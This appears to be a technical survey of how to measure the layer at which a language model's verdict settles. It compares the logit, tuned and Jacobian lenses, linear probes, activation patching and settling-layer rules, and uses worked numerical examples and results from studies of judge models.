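# Measuring where a language model's decision settles: layer-wise readings and sparse autoencoder features

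## What it means for a verdict to settle at a layer

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When a user asks it a question with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no, the network computes its answer through a series of layers, several dozen in most current models. Anyone with access to the model's internals can record its state after each layer and work out which answer that state favours. Often the favoured answer changes in the early layers and then stops changing. The settling layer is the first layer at which the favoured answer matches the model's final answer and continues to match it in every later layer.

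### One question, followed through the model

When a model is given the prompt "Is Canberra the capital of Australia? Answer Yes or No. Answer:", a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens. How it does this depends on the model. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, who present a browser tool for teaching these techniques in *PatchLens* (2026), note that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The model then turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. In the largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model used in much of the early work, each vector has 1,600 numbers and passes through 48 layers.

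Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step as follows, leaving out a rescaling operation:

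$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the state after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the state after attention adds its output. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, it equals the original token's vector plus everything the layers have added. The state after layer 20 is therefore a partial sum with as many entries as the final state, so it makes sense to try reading an answer from it. However, its information may not be in the format the output stage uses.

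A position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the state at "Canberra" cannot reflect the later word "Australia". Only the last position, at the final colon, can use the whole prompt. The model predicts a next token at every position, but the answer comes from the last one, which is the decision position. It is easy to read the wrong position by mistake. For example, the state at "capital" yields a guess at the word after "capital", probably "of".

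After the last layer, the model multiplies the final state by its unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the program running the model either picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to those probabilities.

Because a sampled answer can differ between runs, it is better to define the verdict as the permitted answer with the highest logit at the final layer. With two options, the verdict margin is the logit of one minus the logit of the other. Suppose "Yes" ends with a logit of 14.2 and "No" with 12.7. The margin is 1.5, which makes "Yes" about 4.5 times as probable as "No" ($e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$), or 82% against 18% if the other tokens have negligible probability. A program that samples would print "No" in about 18% of runs, but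 the verdict would be "Yes" in all of them.

The same subtraction works at earlier layers. Suppose that in a 32-layer model the margin first turns positive after layer 16, falls to −0.2 after layer 20, and is positive again from layer 21 on. The reading first matches the verdict at layer 16 and settles at layer 21.

### The instruments

Computing a margin at layer 16 requires a lens, which is a map from that layer's state to token scores. The simplest lens reuses the model's own unembedding matrix, so it gives the answer the model would produce if computation stopped at that layer. Other lenses first apply a correction fitted to each layer.

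A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on a layer's states to predict a label such as the verdict, the correct answer or the length of the prompt. High accuracy on fresh examples is evidence that the state contains information about the label, but it does not show that the model uses that information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes this limit as well established.

Lenses and probes only read a model's internal states, while activation patching changes them. The experimenter copies an internal state from one run of the model into another and checks whether the output changes. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model completes a sentence about the Colosseum with "Rome". When they replace one state in that run with the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the completion becomes "Paris".

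A patch of this kind moves a layer's whole state, which consists of thousands of numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks that state into smaller parts. It is a small network trained to rewrite the state as a sum of a few active directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers hope that features are better units to study. A decision feature is one whose activation predicts the verdict on inputs that were not used to select it.

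### A short history

The idea that a network may reach its answer before its last layer came from image recognition. *Shallow-Deep Networks* (2018) describes adding small classifiers to the inner layers of image networks. These classifiers often gave the right answer early. In up to about half of a network's errors, an inner classifier had been right but the final output was wrong, which the paper calls overthinking.

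Layer-wise reading of language models started with a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*, written under the pseudonym nostalgebraist. The post applied GPT-2's own output map to every intermediate layer, a method it named the logit lens. Early layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, the middle layers often had a fair guess, and later layers refined it. In one exception, a sentence repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", and the model predicted the second "plasma" correctly only in the very last layers. *interpreting GPT* ranks each layer's guesses against the model's final prediction, not the true next word. It also warns that the lens shows only part of what the intermediate states contain.

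Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, defined the closest precursor to the settling layer, again for images. At each layer, they classified an image by the 30 training images with the most similar states. Their "prediction depth" is the earliest layer from which all these classifications match the network's final one. They considered using the true class as the reference but chose the network's own output. Networks were more likely to classify images with a small prediction depth correctly, and networks retrained on different samples of the data agreed on these images more often.

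A year later, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, described "saturation events" in language models, in which one layer's update moves the eventual output token into first place, where it stays through the final layer. They predicted when this had happened so they could stop early, which saved 20% of the computation on average. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) extended the definition from the top token to the second, the third and so on.

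Work on multiple-choice questions has since narrowed the comparison to the answer options. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) reports that the average ranks of the options stop changing at layer 25 in one Qwen model. The boundary is sharper when the options are labeled with letters or Arabic numerals than with Roman numerals, so the layer depends on the question's format as well as its content. Because the ranks are averaged across a dataset, individual questions may settle well before layer 25, or after it.

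### Why "where does the model decide?" has no single answer

All of these definitions concern what someone can read from a layer. The question in the heading asks for more than that, and Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, a study of language models that compare two answers and pick the better one, separate three claims that it runs together. Applied to a verdict, they are:

- Decodable: a lens or probe can predict the verdict from the layer's state.
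- Influential: changing the layer's state changes the verdict.
- Used: the model relied on the particular direction that the lens or probe picks up when it reached its verdict.

Patching and lens readings give different layers. Across the 39 judge models for which Mukherjee and Sitaram had both measurements, patching first flipped the verdict at a median of 0.585 of the model's depth, while a lens could first read the verdict at 0.906. In a 40-layer model, that is roughly layer 23 against layer 36. Patching gave the earlier layer in 34 of the 39 models. Their explanation is that a middle layer can hold the deciding information in a form that later layers can use but a lens cannot yet translate. The figures are approximate because they patched at only ten depths, on a small sample of items per model. The lens figure also marks the first layer whose reading matches the final verdict, so the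 settling layer, from which every reading must match, is either the same layer or a later one.

The Eiffel Tower patch is a similar case. Read through the lens, the copied layer-20 state had "France" in first place and "Paris" in third, but inserting it was enough to make the model answer "Paris".

A verdict can be decodable from information that played no part in it. For example, a loan officer might decide applications on income and debts alone, though each file also contains a phone number. If people in some area codes earn more than people in others, an outsider who sees only the phone numbers can predict the officer's decisions quite well, even though changing a phone number would change no decision. Evidence of influence doesn't establish what the officer used either. Swapping one applicant's entire file for another's may well change the outcome, but it doesn't show which line of the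 file mattered.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the correct order, a task for which the right mechanism is known. Probes could predict each position's nesting depth from the residual stream, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, but erasing the direction the probes used did not lower accuracy. Accuracy depended on a single attention link from each closing bracket to its opening partner. Masking that link cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while masking a random link cut it by 1.4 points.

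Even here, "not used" would be too strong, because further interventions by Sharma and colleagues indicated that the erased directions help compute where attention goes. Barez and colleagues note more generally that a model may hold the same information twice, so that erasing one copy changes nothing. Use is hard to establish or rule out, and Mukherjee and Sitaram claim only the other two for their judges.

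### The model's verdict and the correct answer

A probe learns to predict whatever label it is trained on. For a yes/no question, that label can be the model's answer or the correct answer, and the two differ in the cases that interest most investigators. On LLMBar, a benchmark built so that the better-looking of two answers is the worse one, the verdicts of 50 judge models agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time. A probe that Mukherjee and Sitaram trained on the same models' states to predict the human labels reached 84.6%. This probe cannot locate the layer at which the judges settled, because their verdicts differed from the human labels on more than half of the items. Locating that layer requires a probe trained to predict the model's own verdict.

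The same states can give very different results for the two labels. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports separate probes for whether a model would go on to stand by an answer or abstain, and for whether the answer was correct. In Gemma 3 27B, at the layer where the decision was easiest to read, the decision accounted for 58% of the variance in its probe's output, while correctness accounted for 3% of the variance in the correctness probe's output. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) also distinguishes the answer a model eventually gives from the one its probabilities favour at an earlier moment.

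When a probe is right where the model is wrong, the logits may still contain the information needed to answer correctly. Suppose the "No" logit is always 10, while the "Yes" logit is 8 when yes is correct and 6 when it is not. The verdict is always No, but the margin between "Yes" and "No" is −2 when yes is correct and −4 when it is not. A probe on the final state can get every question right, but so can moving the threshold on the margin from 0 to −3. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) makes this point with a similar counterexample. A fair test compares the probe with a second classifier trained on the logits.

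### Repeatability and validity

A measurement is repeatable if it gives the same result when made again, and valid if it captures what its user claims. Barez and colleagues score the two separately in their scheme for evaluating interpretability work. For stability, they ask whether a finding holds under a new random seed, a small change of settings or a paraphrase of the input. For causal validity, they ask whether removing a component disrupts the behaviour and whether the component alone is enough to preserve it.

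A lens reading can easily be repeatable without being accurate. With fixed weights and a fixed prompt, the reading is the same on every run, apart from small rounding differences between machines. If the lens does not suit layer 15, it will give the same wrong reading there every time. Repeatability still matters, because a reading that changes from run to run cannot support a claim about any single question, even if it is accurate on average.

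A second run of the LLMBar probe with another seed reproduced its accuracy to within 0.012. That is good repeatability, but it doesn't show what the probe tracks. A classifier that sees only the length of the answers scores 0.80 on the same benchmark, so a probe could repeat this well while tracking only length. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed length and eight other surface features before training. Accuracy fell from 0.846 to 0.686, compared with 0.507 for shuffled labels, so the probe used something beyond the measured surface features, though a good part of its original accuracy probably depended on them.

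*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) sets a stricter standard for readings on yes/no questions about cause and effect. A reading counts only if it reverses when the experimenter minimally changes the question to reverse the causal direction, and only if control directions, including a random one, stay at chance on the same test. Rerunning the original question cannot check either requirement.

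## Reading the verdict at every layer

To read a verdict at every layer, an investigator runs the model on a prompt, saves the residual stream at the decision position after each layer, and converts each saved state into a verdict margin. Four tools can do the conversion: the logit lens, the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens and a trained probe. They can give different readings of the same state, mostly in the early and middle layers. The prompt matters as much as the tool, because a margin compares only the tokens the investigator chose.

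### Setting up the prompt

The simplest design is a forced choice between two one-token options, in a prompt that stops where the answer should start. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) uses unfinished sentences such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model can continue with "justified" or "wrong". The decision position is the last token of the unfinished sentence. In a chat format, it is the last token of the marker that opens the model's turn, not the last word of the question.

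Whether an option is a single token depends on the tokenizer and on the preceding text. In many vocabularies, "Yes" and " Yes", with a leading space, are different tokens. After a prompt ending in "Answer:", the model usually produces the one with the space, so reading the other means tracking a token the model rarely produces there. If an option needs several tokens, researchers usually read only the first, which fails when two options begin with the same token. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of models that give in to a majority, removes any token that two candidates share. If a candidate has no token left, the study excludes the item from that candidate's statistics.

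One option can also have several spellings. A model choosing between A and B may put some of its probability on "b" or "second", and a reading of the capital letters alone would miss it. The remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the tokens that express an option. In terms of their logits $z$, the combined score for B is

$$s_B = \log\left(e^{z_{\text{B}}} + e^{z_{\text{b}}} + e^{z_{\text{second}}}\right)$$

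Suppose the logits are 12.3 for "A", 12.0 for "B", 11.0 for "b" and 10.5 for "second". If only the capital letters count, A wins by 0.3. Including the other spellings raises B's score to 12.46, so B wins by 0.16, assuming A's other spellings have negligible probability. The list of spellings should be the same at every layer and leave out tokens with another common use. For example, "a" is also the English article, so its logit can be high for reasons unrelated to option A.

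Even a complete list doesn't help if the model wouldn't begin its reply with an option. Chat models often open with a phrase such as "My answer is", or refuse. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token scores with the answers that instruction-tuned models (trained further to follow requests) then wrote. The scores heavily misrepresented the written answers, and were more sensitive to the prompt's format and more biased toward particular options. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that first-token scoring made sense for earlier models such as GPT-3, which followed instructions too poorly for anyone to interpret their free text. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the written answers generally scored higher than the first-token ones.

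Two checks catch most of these problems. One is to add up the final-layer probability of all the option tokens. If the total is 3%, the margin compares two replies the model was unlikely to give. The other is to have the model write out its answer on a sample of items and count how often the written answer matches the verdict.

The last step in the set-up is to run every item with the options in both orders. Let $m_1$ be the margin of "A" over "B" when some answer X is option A, and $m_2$ the same margin when X is option B. Then $(m_1 - m_2)/2$ is the model's preference for X, and $(m_1 + m_2)/2$ is its lean toward whatever is labeled A. If $m_1 = 2.1$ and $m_2 = 0.9$, the preference for X is 0.6 and the lean is 1.5. The model answers "A" both times, so it chooses X in the first order and rejects it in the second. Someone who ran only the first order would have recorded a clear choice of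 X. The same calculation works at every layer, so it can separate the depth at which the lean appears from the depth at which the preference does. Averaging the two orders hides these contradictions, so it is worth reporting how often they occur.

### The logit lens

The logit lens ignores everything that the layers after $\ell$ would add and applies the model's output stage, a normalization followed by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, straight to $h_\ell$:

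$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

For a verdict, only two rows of the matrix matter. With $w_{\text{Yes}}$ and $w_{\text{No}}$ for those rows, the margin at layer $\ell$ is

$$m_\ell = (w_{\text{Yes}} - w_{\text{No}}) \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

This method needs the model's weights and saved states, but no fitting or labels. The normalization is easy to forget, and omitting it can change the sign of the margin because it multiplies each entry of the state by its own learned weight. It also rescales the whole state, which alone would not affect the sign. At the final layer, the formula should reproduce the model's logits exactly. If it doesn't, a likely cause is that the software library has already normalized the last state it returns, so the code normalizes it twice.

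How well the lens works at earlier layers varies widely between models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) tested it on several families of open models in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 for the passage they show. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, the token it ranked first was often the input token in more than half of the layers. This is a good reason to keep answer words out of the text the model is judging, as Liga and colleagues do.

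Belrose and colleagues also measured the lens's bias, meaning how far its average prediction over a large body of text differs from the model's average output. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the difference was 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the average outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by 0.0068 bits. They conclude that the sequence of lens predictions doesn't behave like a belief updated on evidence, because a rational belief should not move in a direction an observer can predict.

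This kind of bias distorts the apparent settling layer of a yes/no verdict. Suppose the lens's margin at layer 12 averages 2.0 in favour of "Yes" over questions that the model answers "Yes" and "No" equally often. Questions whose final answer is "Yes" will then seem to settle early and those whose final answer is "No" will seem to settle late, even if the model processes both alike. A question with a margin of 0.7 at that layer reads as "Yes", although its margin is 1.3 below the average. Subtracting each layer's average margin roughly corrects for this if the average comes from a balanced set of other questions.

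Despite these problems, the logit lens is often good enough. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that on easy items it located their judges' verdicts at the same depth as the tuned lens, which takes much more work to set up.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues trace the logit lens's errors to two causes. The later layers' additions may not average out to zero, and the directions that carry a given piece of information drift from layer to layer. The tuned lens corrects both with a fitted matrix $A_\ell$ and a fitted vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

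$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Fitting starts with $A_\ell$ as the identity matrix, and the model stays frozen throughout. The training program runs ordinary text through the model and adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the lens's next-token distribution and the model's final one. This divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Training needs no human labels because the target is the model's own output. Belrose and colleagues used 250 training steps of $2^{18}$ tokens each, or about 66 million tokens. In a model whose states have 4,096 entries, each layer's correction has about 16.8 million numbers.

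The result was less biased than the logit lens and predicted the model's output better in every model they tested. A lens fitted to one model also worked on a fine-tuned version of that model. When they applied a lens fitted to LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, the divergence between the lens's predictions and Vicuna's output rose by at most 0.3 bits per byte of text on one dataset and did not rise significantly on the other.

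Researchers disagree about whether the final output is the right target for training a lens. Belrose and colleagues regard it as a safeguard, since a lens trained to imitate the model isn't rewarded for extracting information that the model never expresses. Their interventions partly support this, because the directions that most affect the lens also tend to have a large effect on the model. The paper that introduced the Jacobian lens objects that this target rewards correlation with the final output. In its comparisons, the tuned lens tended to "skip ahead" to the output on prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step.

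This objection matters a great deal for settling layers. Suppose a model nearly always answers "No" to questions containing the word "always", and the fitting text includes many such questions. The tuned lens could then learn to read "No" at layer 5 from the presence of the word, even if the model only computes its answer at layer 20. The reading would correctly predict the verdict but put the settling layer much too early. So an early reading from a tuned lens is best taken to mean only that the verdict was predictable by that layer.

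### The Jacobian lens

Researchers at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It estimates how changes to a model's internal state would change the output, whereas the tuned lens learns which outputs tend to follow a state.

The calculation starts with a small change to the state at layer $\ell$ and position $i$. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final state at that position and at later ones. For small changes the shift is roughly proportional, and a matrix of slopes, the Jacobian, describes it. Suppose that raising one entry of the layer-16 state by 0.1 raises an entry of the final state by 0.08 in one context and by 0.02 in another. The slopes are 0.8 and 0.2, and the average is 0.5. The lens uses such averages for every pair of entries, taken over positions and over 1,000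 prompts that resemble the text models train on:

$$J_\ell = \operatorname{mean}_{p,\,i,\,j \ge i}\;\frac{\partial h_L^{(j)}}{\partial h_\ell^{(i)}}$$

Here $p$ runs over the prompts, $i$ over the positions of the changed state and $j$ over that position and all later ones, and $h_L$ is the final state. To read a state, the lens multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the usual output stage:

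$$\mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

The Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens when $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. The two agree closely in the last several layers. In earlier layers, the Jacobian lens can recover interpretable content where the logit lens does not. Even so, the Anthropic researchers describe the logit lens as quite useful in practice, and they prefer it to the tuned lens for inspecting intermediate computation.

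In one of their examples, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2 - 2$ silently while copying an unrelated sentence. At a token in the middle of the copied sentence, the lens first ranked words such as "arithmetic" highly, then "nine", then "seven". In the final layers, it ranked the next token of the copied sentence highest. Those layers are less useful for finding unspoken thoughts, but they can still be used to read a verdict, because the verdict is the next token.

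The middle layers are harder to use. If the top-ranked tokens there are all unrelated to the decision, the margin between "Yes" and "No" may compare two tokens that both score poorly, so it helps to check how high the options rank in the whole vocabulary. *Silent Dissent* counts a candidate as present only if it is among the top 100 tokens, in vocabularies of 128,256 to 262,144 tokens depending on the model, and subtracts the rate at which an unrelated control candidate reaches the top 100.

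The lens averages over ordinary text to remove whatever is peculiar to one prompt, but this could also hide a verdict. If a prompt labels two essays A and B, the link between the second essay and the letter "B" exists only in that prompt, so a middle layer might already favour the second essay while the lens shows nothing for "B". The average also covers later positions, so a high score for "No" may mean that the model is disposed to write "No" soon, not necessarily next. The Anthropic researchers tried a version restricted to the current position and found qualitatively similar results.

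The lens also gives noisy readings in roughly the first third of the network. Barez and colleagues put the useful range in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 38% to 92% of the depth. *U-Space* (2026), which uses the lens to study uncertainty, describes a variant, the R-Lens, that limits the build-up of errors in the slopes and gives cleaner readings in earlier layers.

Fitting a lens requires running the model backwards to obtain the slopes, but this is done only once for each version of a model, whatever the later task. After that, each reading takes a single matrix product, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, hosts fitted lenses for several open models. Anyone downloading one should check which version of the model it was fitted to. The Gemma lens there was fitted to the base model, so *Silent Dissent* fitted a new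 one to the instruction-tuned version, using 100 sequences of Wikipedia text.

### Trained probes

A probe needs neither the unembedding matrix nor single-token options. It learns its own direction at each layer from labeled examples. For a two-way label, a linear probe computes

$$p_\ell = \sigma(w_\ell \cdot h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The investigator saves the layer's state for each item, fits $w_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ on some of the items, and measures accuracy on the rest. To study settling, this has to be done separately for each layer. A probe that combines readings from all layers may be more accurate, but it can't show which of them held the answer.

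Held-out items are essential because these states are so large. With 256 labeled items and 5,120 numbers per state, a linear probe can nearly always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. To limit this, Mukherjee and Sitaram compress the states to 48 numbers and penalize large weights. They also use five-fold cross-validation, which splits the items into fifths and, for each fifth, trains a probe on the other four and tests it on that one. If the data include both orders of each question, the two copies belong in the same fifth. Otherwise the probe can be tested on a question it was trained on.

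The shuffled-label control assigns the labels to items at random and repeats the whole procedure. A sound procedure should then score about 50% on a balanced two-way label. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting the difference between the real and the control accuracy, known as selectivity. They also recommend using the simplest probe that works, because a very flexible probe may compute the answer itself from information in the state. They warn that a probe's failure does not show that the information is missing.

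Choosing the best layer can inflate accuracy as well. With 40 layers and a small test set, at least one layer will do well partly by luck. Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *VERA*, a method for estimating when a judge model is right, by fitting on one set of items and choosing the layer on another. The accuracy to report then comes from a third set.

None of these controls detects a probe that relies on a shortcut such as answer length, because shuffling breaks every link to the label, including the link from length.

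### The label decides what a probe measures

A probe trained on the model's own verdicts reads its decision, while one trained on human labels reads what the model could have said. These are hard to tell apart when the model is usually right. If it answers 95% of questions correctly, a probe that tracks only the correct answer will predict its verdicts with 95% accuracy. Scoring the probe only on questions the model got wrong shows which one it tracks, because a probe that tracks the decision will still predict the verdict, while one that tracks the correct answer will mispredict it every time.

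Xu and colleagues use a third label, whether the verdict was correct. This label can easily correlate with the verdict itself. Suppose a judge picks A 100 times and is right in 80 of them, and picks B 100 times and is right in 40. Then A makes up 67% of its correct verdicts but only 25% of its incorrect ones, so the average state for correct verdicts will differ from the average for incorrect ones partly because the correct group has a larger share of A verdicts. Xu and colleagues therefore compare correct with incorrect verdicts separately for A and for B. On two judging tasks and two Qwen3 models, the resulting score separated correct from incorrect verdicts better than the models' stated confidence or their output probabilities did.

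### What fifty judge models could have said

On the adversarial part of LLMBar, the verdicts of the 50 judges that Mukherjee and Sitaram studied scored 0.456, averaged over both answer orders. The residual-stream probe scored 0.846, or 0.686 after surface features were removed and 0.507 with shuffled labels. In a single order the judges did slightly better, at 0.483, because a bias toward one position partly masked their bias toward longer answers. Of the 50 judges, 72% were below chance, though their median accuracy on the easy items was 89%.

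A second check on surface features supports the same conclusion as the first. On a subset where length gave no clue, the probe scored 0.684 and the verdicts 0.482. So the judges' verdicts did not reflect all the information in their states about which answer was better.

The gap between 0.456 and 0.846 still overstates how much information the judges had but left out of their verdicts. The probe was trained on labels from this benchmark, while the verdicts were produced without them. Because the verdicts are below chance, reversing every one would give 0.544, and a trained reader can learn to do that. The study's appendix has a fairer comparison, between two trained readers. The one restricted to the final layer scored 0.582, while the one that also used the middle layers scored 0.738. That difference of about 16 points is better evidence that the middle layers contained information missing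 from the output. Logit-lens readings without training did not recover this information, since they disagreed with the human labels at every depth on the adversarial items.

LLMBar is also an unusually favourable case. The table below covers all eight paired-answer benchmarks in the study. The "length alone" column shows the accuracy of a classifier given only the answers' lengths.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict, one order | Verdict, both orders | Residual-stream probe |
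|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.620 | 0.684 | 0.907 |
| LLMBar-adversarial | 0.80 | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.846 |
| RewardBench (easy) | 0.77 | 0.690 | 0.815 | 0.879 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.626 | 0.697 | 0.756 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.566 | 0.616 | 0.631 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.548 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.564 | 0.608 | 0.647 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.551 | 0.582 | 0.555 |

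The probe has a large advantage only where length predicts the human label. On JudgeBench the advantage is negligible once the verdicts use both orders, and on HH-RLHF the verdicts do better than the probe. Mukherjee and Sitaram conclude that reading the model's internals helps when a surface feature has biased the output. They suggest trying it when length alone predicts the labels with about 0.75 accuracy or more, a threshold they took from these same eight benchmarks.

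Mukherjee and Sitaram then had the judges score one answer at a time against a rubric, so there was no second answer that could be longer or come first. They used two benchmarks in Indian languages, each with 80 human-scored items. The probes had no advantage over the judges' own scores. On one benchmark, the correlation with human scores was −0.006 for the judges' own scores and 0.017 for the probe. On the other, it was 0.013 and −0.053. Mukherjee and Sitaram had predicted this and count it as support for their explanation. But all four correlations are close to zero, so the result is equally consistent with the judges having no useful information about these answers at any layer. Lai and colleagues (2025) had earlier found that combining layers did help when judges scored single answers, though they used a different method and other datasets.

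The probes also transferred poorly between benchmarks. A probe trained on LLMBar and applied to RewardBench 2, without any labels from the new benchmark, scored 29 points below the judges' own verdicts. When the researchers left each benchmark out of training in turn, the probe beat the verdicts on only one of the eight. Probes transferred somewhat better between models. A probe trained on the other 49 judges beat an unseen judge's LLMBar verdicts by about 8 points on average, but it did slightly worse than the verdicts on JudgeBench and RewardBench 2. These failures suggest that much of what the probes learned was specific to each benchmark, so a probe's accuracy on one benchmark is weak evidence about what it measures on another.

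### Which reader to choose

The logit lens is the natural starting point for a forced choice between single tokens, since it needs no fitting and is easy to check at the final layer. The Jacobian lens is the next step if the logit lens's average margin leans strongly toward one option in the layers of interest, or if the options rank far down the vocabulary. It is especially convenient when someone has already fitted one to the same version of the model. The tuned lens suits the separate question of how early the state predicts the final output, and its early-layer readings need the most caution.

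A probe is the better choice when the options take several tokens or no lens gives sensible readings, provided there are a few hundred labeled items. A probe meant to locate a decision must be trained on the model's own verdicts, which need no human annotation. Training it on human labels instead tests whether the model had the information for a better answer. The probe needs new labels whenever the type of question changes.

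When others will rely on a result, it is worth using two readers that fail in different ways, such as the Jacobian lens and a probe trained on verdicts. If one gives a settling layer of 19 and the other gives 27, reporting that range is more honest than reporting either number alone.

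## Choosing a rule for the settling layer

A lens or probe gives one reading per layer, and a rule turns those readings into a single layer number. Researchers use several rules, which can give very different results. Suppose an eight-layer model answers "Yes" to a question, and its margins of "Yes" over "No", from the first layer to the last, are −0.2, 0.1, −0.3, 0.4, 1.1, 0.9, 2.4 and 3.0.

| Rule | The layer it picks | Result here |
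|---|---|---|
| First match | The first layer whose reading agrees with the final verdict | 2 |
| Lasting match | The first layer from which the reading agrees with the verdict and never departs from it | 4 |
| Half margin | The first layer where the margin reaches half its final size, here 1.5 | 7 |
| Steepest change | The layer where the margin rises most over the layer before | 7 |
| Levelling off | The layer after which accuracy over many questions stops improving | Needs a set of questions |

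For the same model, question and lens, these results range from a quarter to seven eighths of the way through the model. A claim that a model "decides at layer 7" therefore means little until its author names the rule. Strictly, "settling layer" refers to the lasting match. The half-margin and steepest-change rules agree here only by chance. If the margin at layer 5 were 1.6 instead of 1.1, the half-margin rule would give layer 5, but the steepest rise would still be at layer 7.

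### What speaks for each rule

The first match shows the least computation after which the eventual answer can appear. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) therefore recorded the first layer at which the model's eventual output token crossed a given rank in the vocabulary. They also recorded the last crossing and found qualitatively similar results.

The rule suits that task better than it suits a yes/no verdict, because the right token rarely reaches the top of a vocabulary of tens of thousands by luck. Chance matches are a serious problem when there are only two options. If the early readings were independent coin flips, the reading at layer 1 would match the final verdict for half of all questions, and at least one of the first three readings would match it for seven out of eight.

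A default answer distorts the first match in the same way as a biased lens. When Gupta and colleagues gave Pythia-6.9B reviews to label as positive or negative, the model on average favoured "positive" until the last layer. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, its leading option kept switching, though it leaned somewhat toward A in the middle layers. One precaution is to ignore matches before the first layer where the answer options are the top-ranked tokens, which for MMLU means that the top four are A, B, C and D. Gupta and colleagues found that models usually reach this point within the first half of their layers.

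Even with a full vocabulary, an early match may not last. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports when the correct next token first reaches the top of a tuned-lens reading in a 12-layer model, which it calls "first lock-in". Over 204,800 tokens, 47% of the correct tokens reached the top at some layer, but only 39% were there at the end. So a later layer moved another token ahead of about one in six of the tokens that had "locked in".

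The lasting match removes this problem and most of the effect of luck. Suppose the readings are coin flips up to layer 10 and agree with the verdict from layer 11 on. The lasting match will then come one layer too early on average, because the flips just before layer 11 sometimes agree by chance. In a real model, each layer's state is the previous one plus an update, so readings from neighbouring layers resemble each other and the error may be somewhat larger.

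This rule has the opposite weakness, since one stray reading near the end can move the result a long way. If the margin at layer 7 in the example were −0.1 instead of 2.4, the settling layer would jump from 4 to 8. It therefore helps to report how often the reading changes sides, which is three times in the original example. *What do your logits know?* counts these flips for three models that answer yes/no questions about images. Adding noise to the images or asking about less prominent objects increased the number of flips and made the readings take longer to converge.

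Studies also differ in how they treat answers that change in the last layer. The definition in *Looking Beyond The Top-1* allows only layers before the last, so a token that becomes the top prediction in the last layer has no settling layer. An average over the remaining tokens is too early because it leaves out the latest cases. For verdicts, it is simpler to assign these cases to the last layer and report how many there are.

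The half-margin rule uses the size of the margin as well as its sign, so it indicates when the model has built up much of its preference. It works poorly when the final margin is small. If that margin is 0.2, the threshold is 0.1, which a noisy reading can reach at almost any depth. The rule also depends on how the logits grow. If the last two layers triple every difference between logits, the half-margin point moves toward the end even though the order of the options hasn't changed. The analyst again has to choose between the first crossing and the lasting one, because a margin can cross the halfway mark and fall back.

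A related rule compares each layer's whole next-token distribution with the final layer's. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) measures the distance between them with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, and treats a token as settled when a measure based on this distance falls below a fixed threshold. The choice of threshold affects which layer counts as the settling layer. In the eight-layer example, the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" is 60% at layer 4, then 75%, 71%, 92% and finally 95%. The decision settles at layer 7 if "settled" means within 5 percentage points of the final value, but at layer 5 if it means within 25 points.

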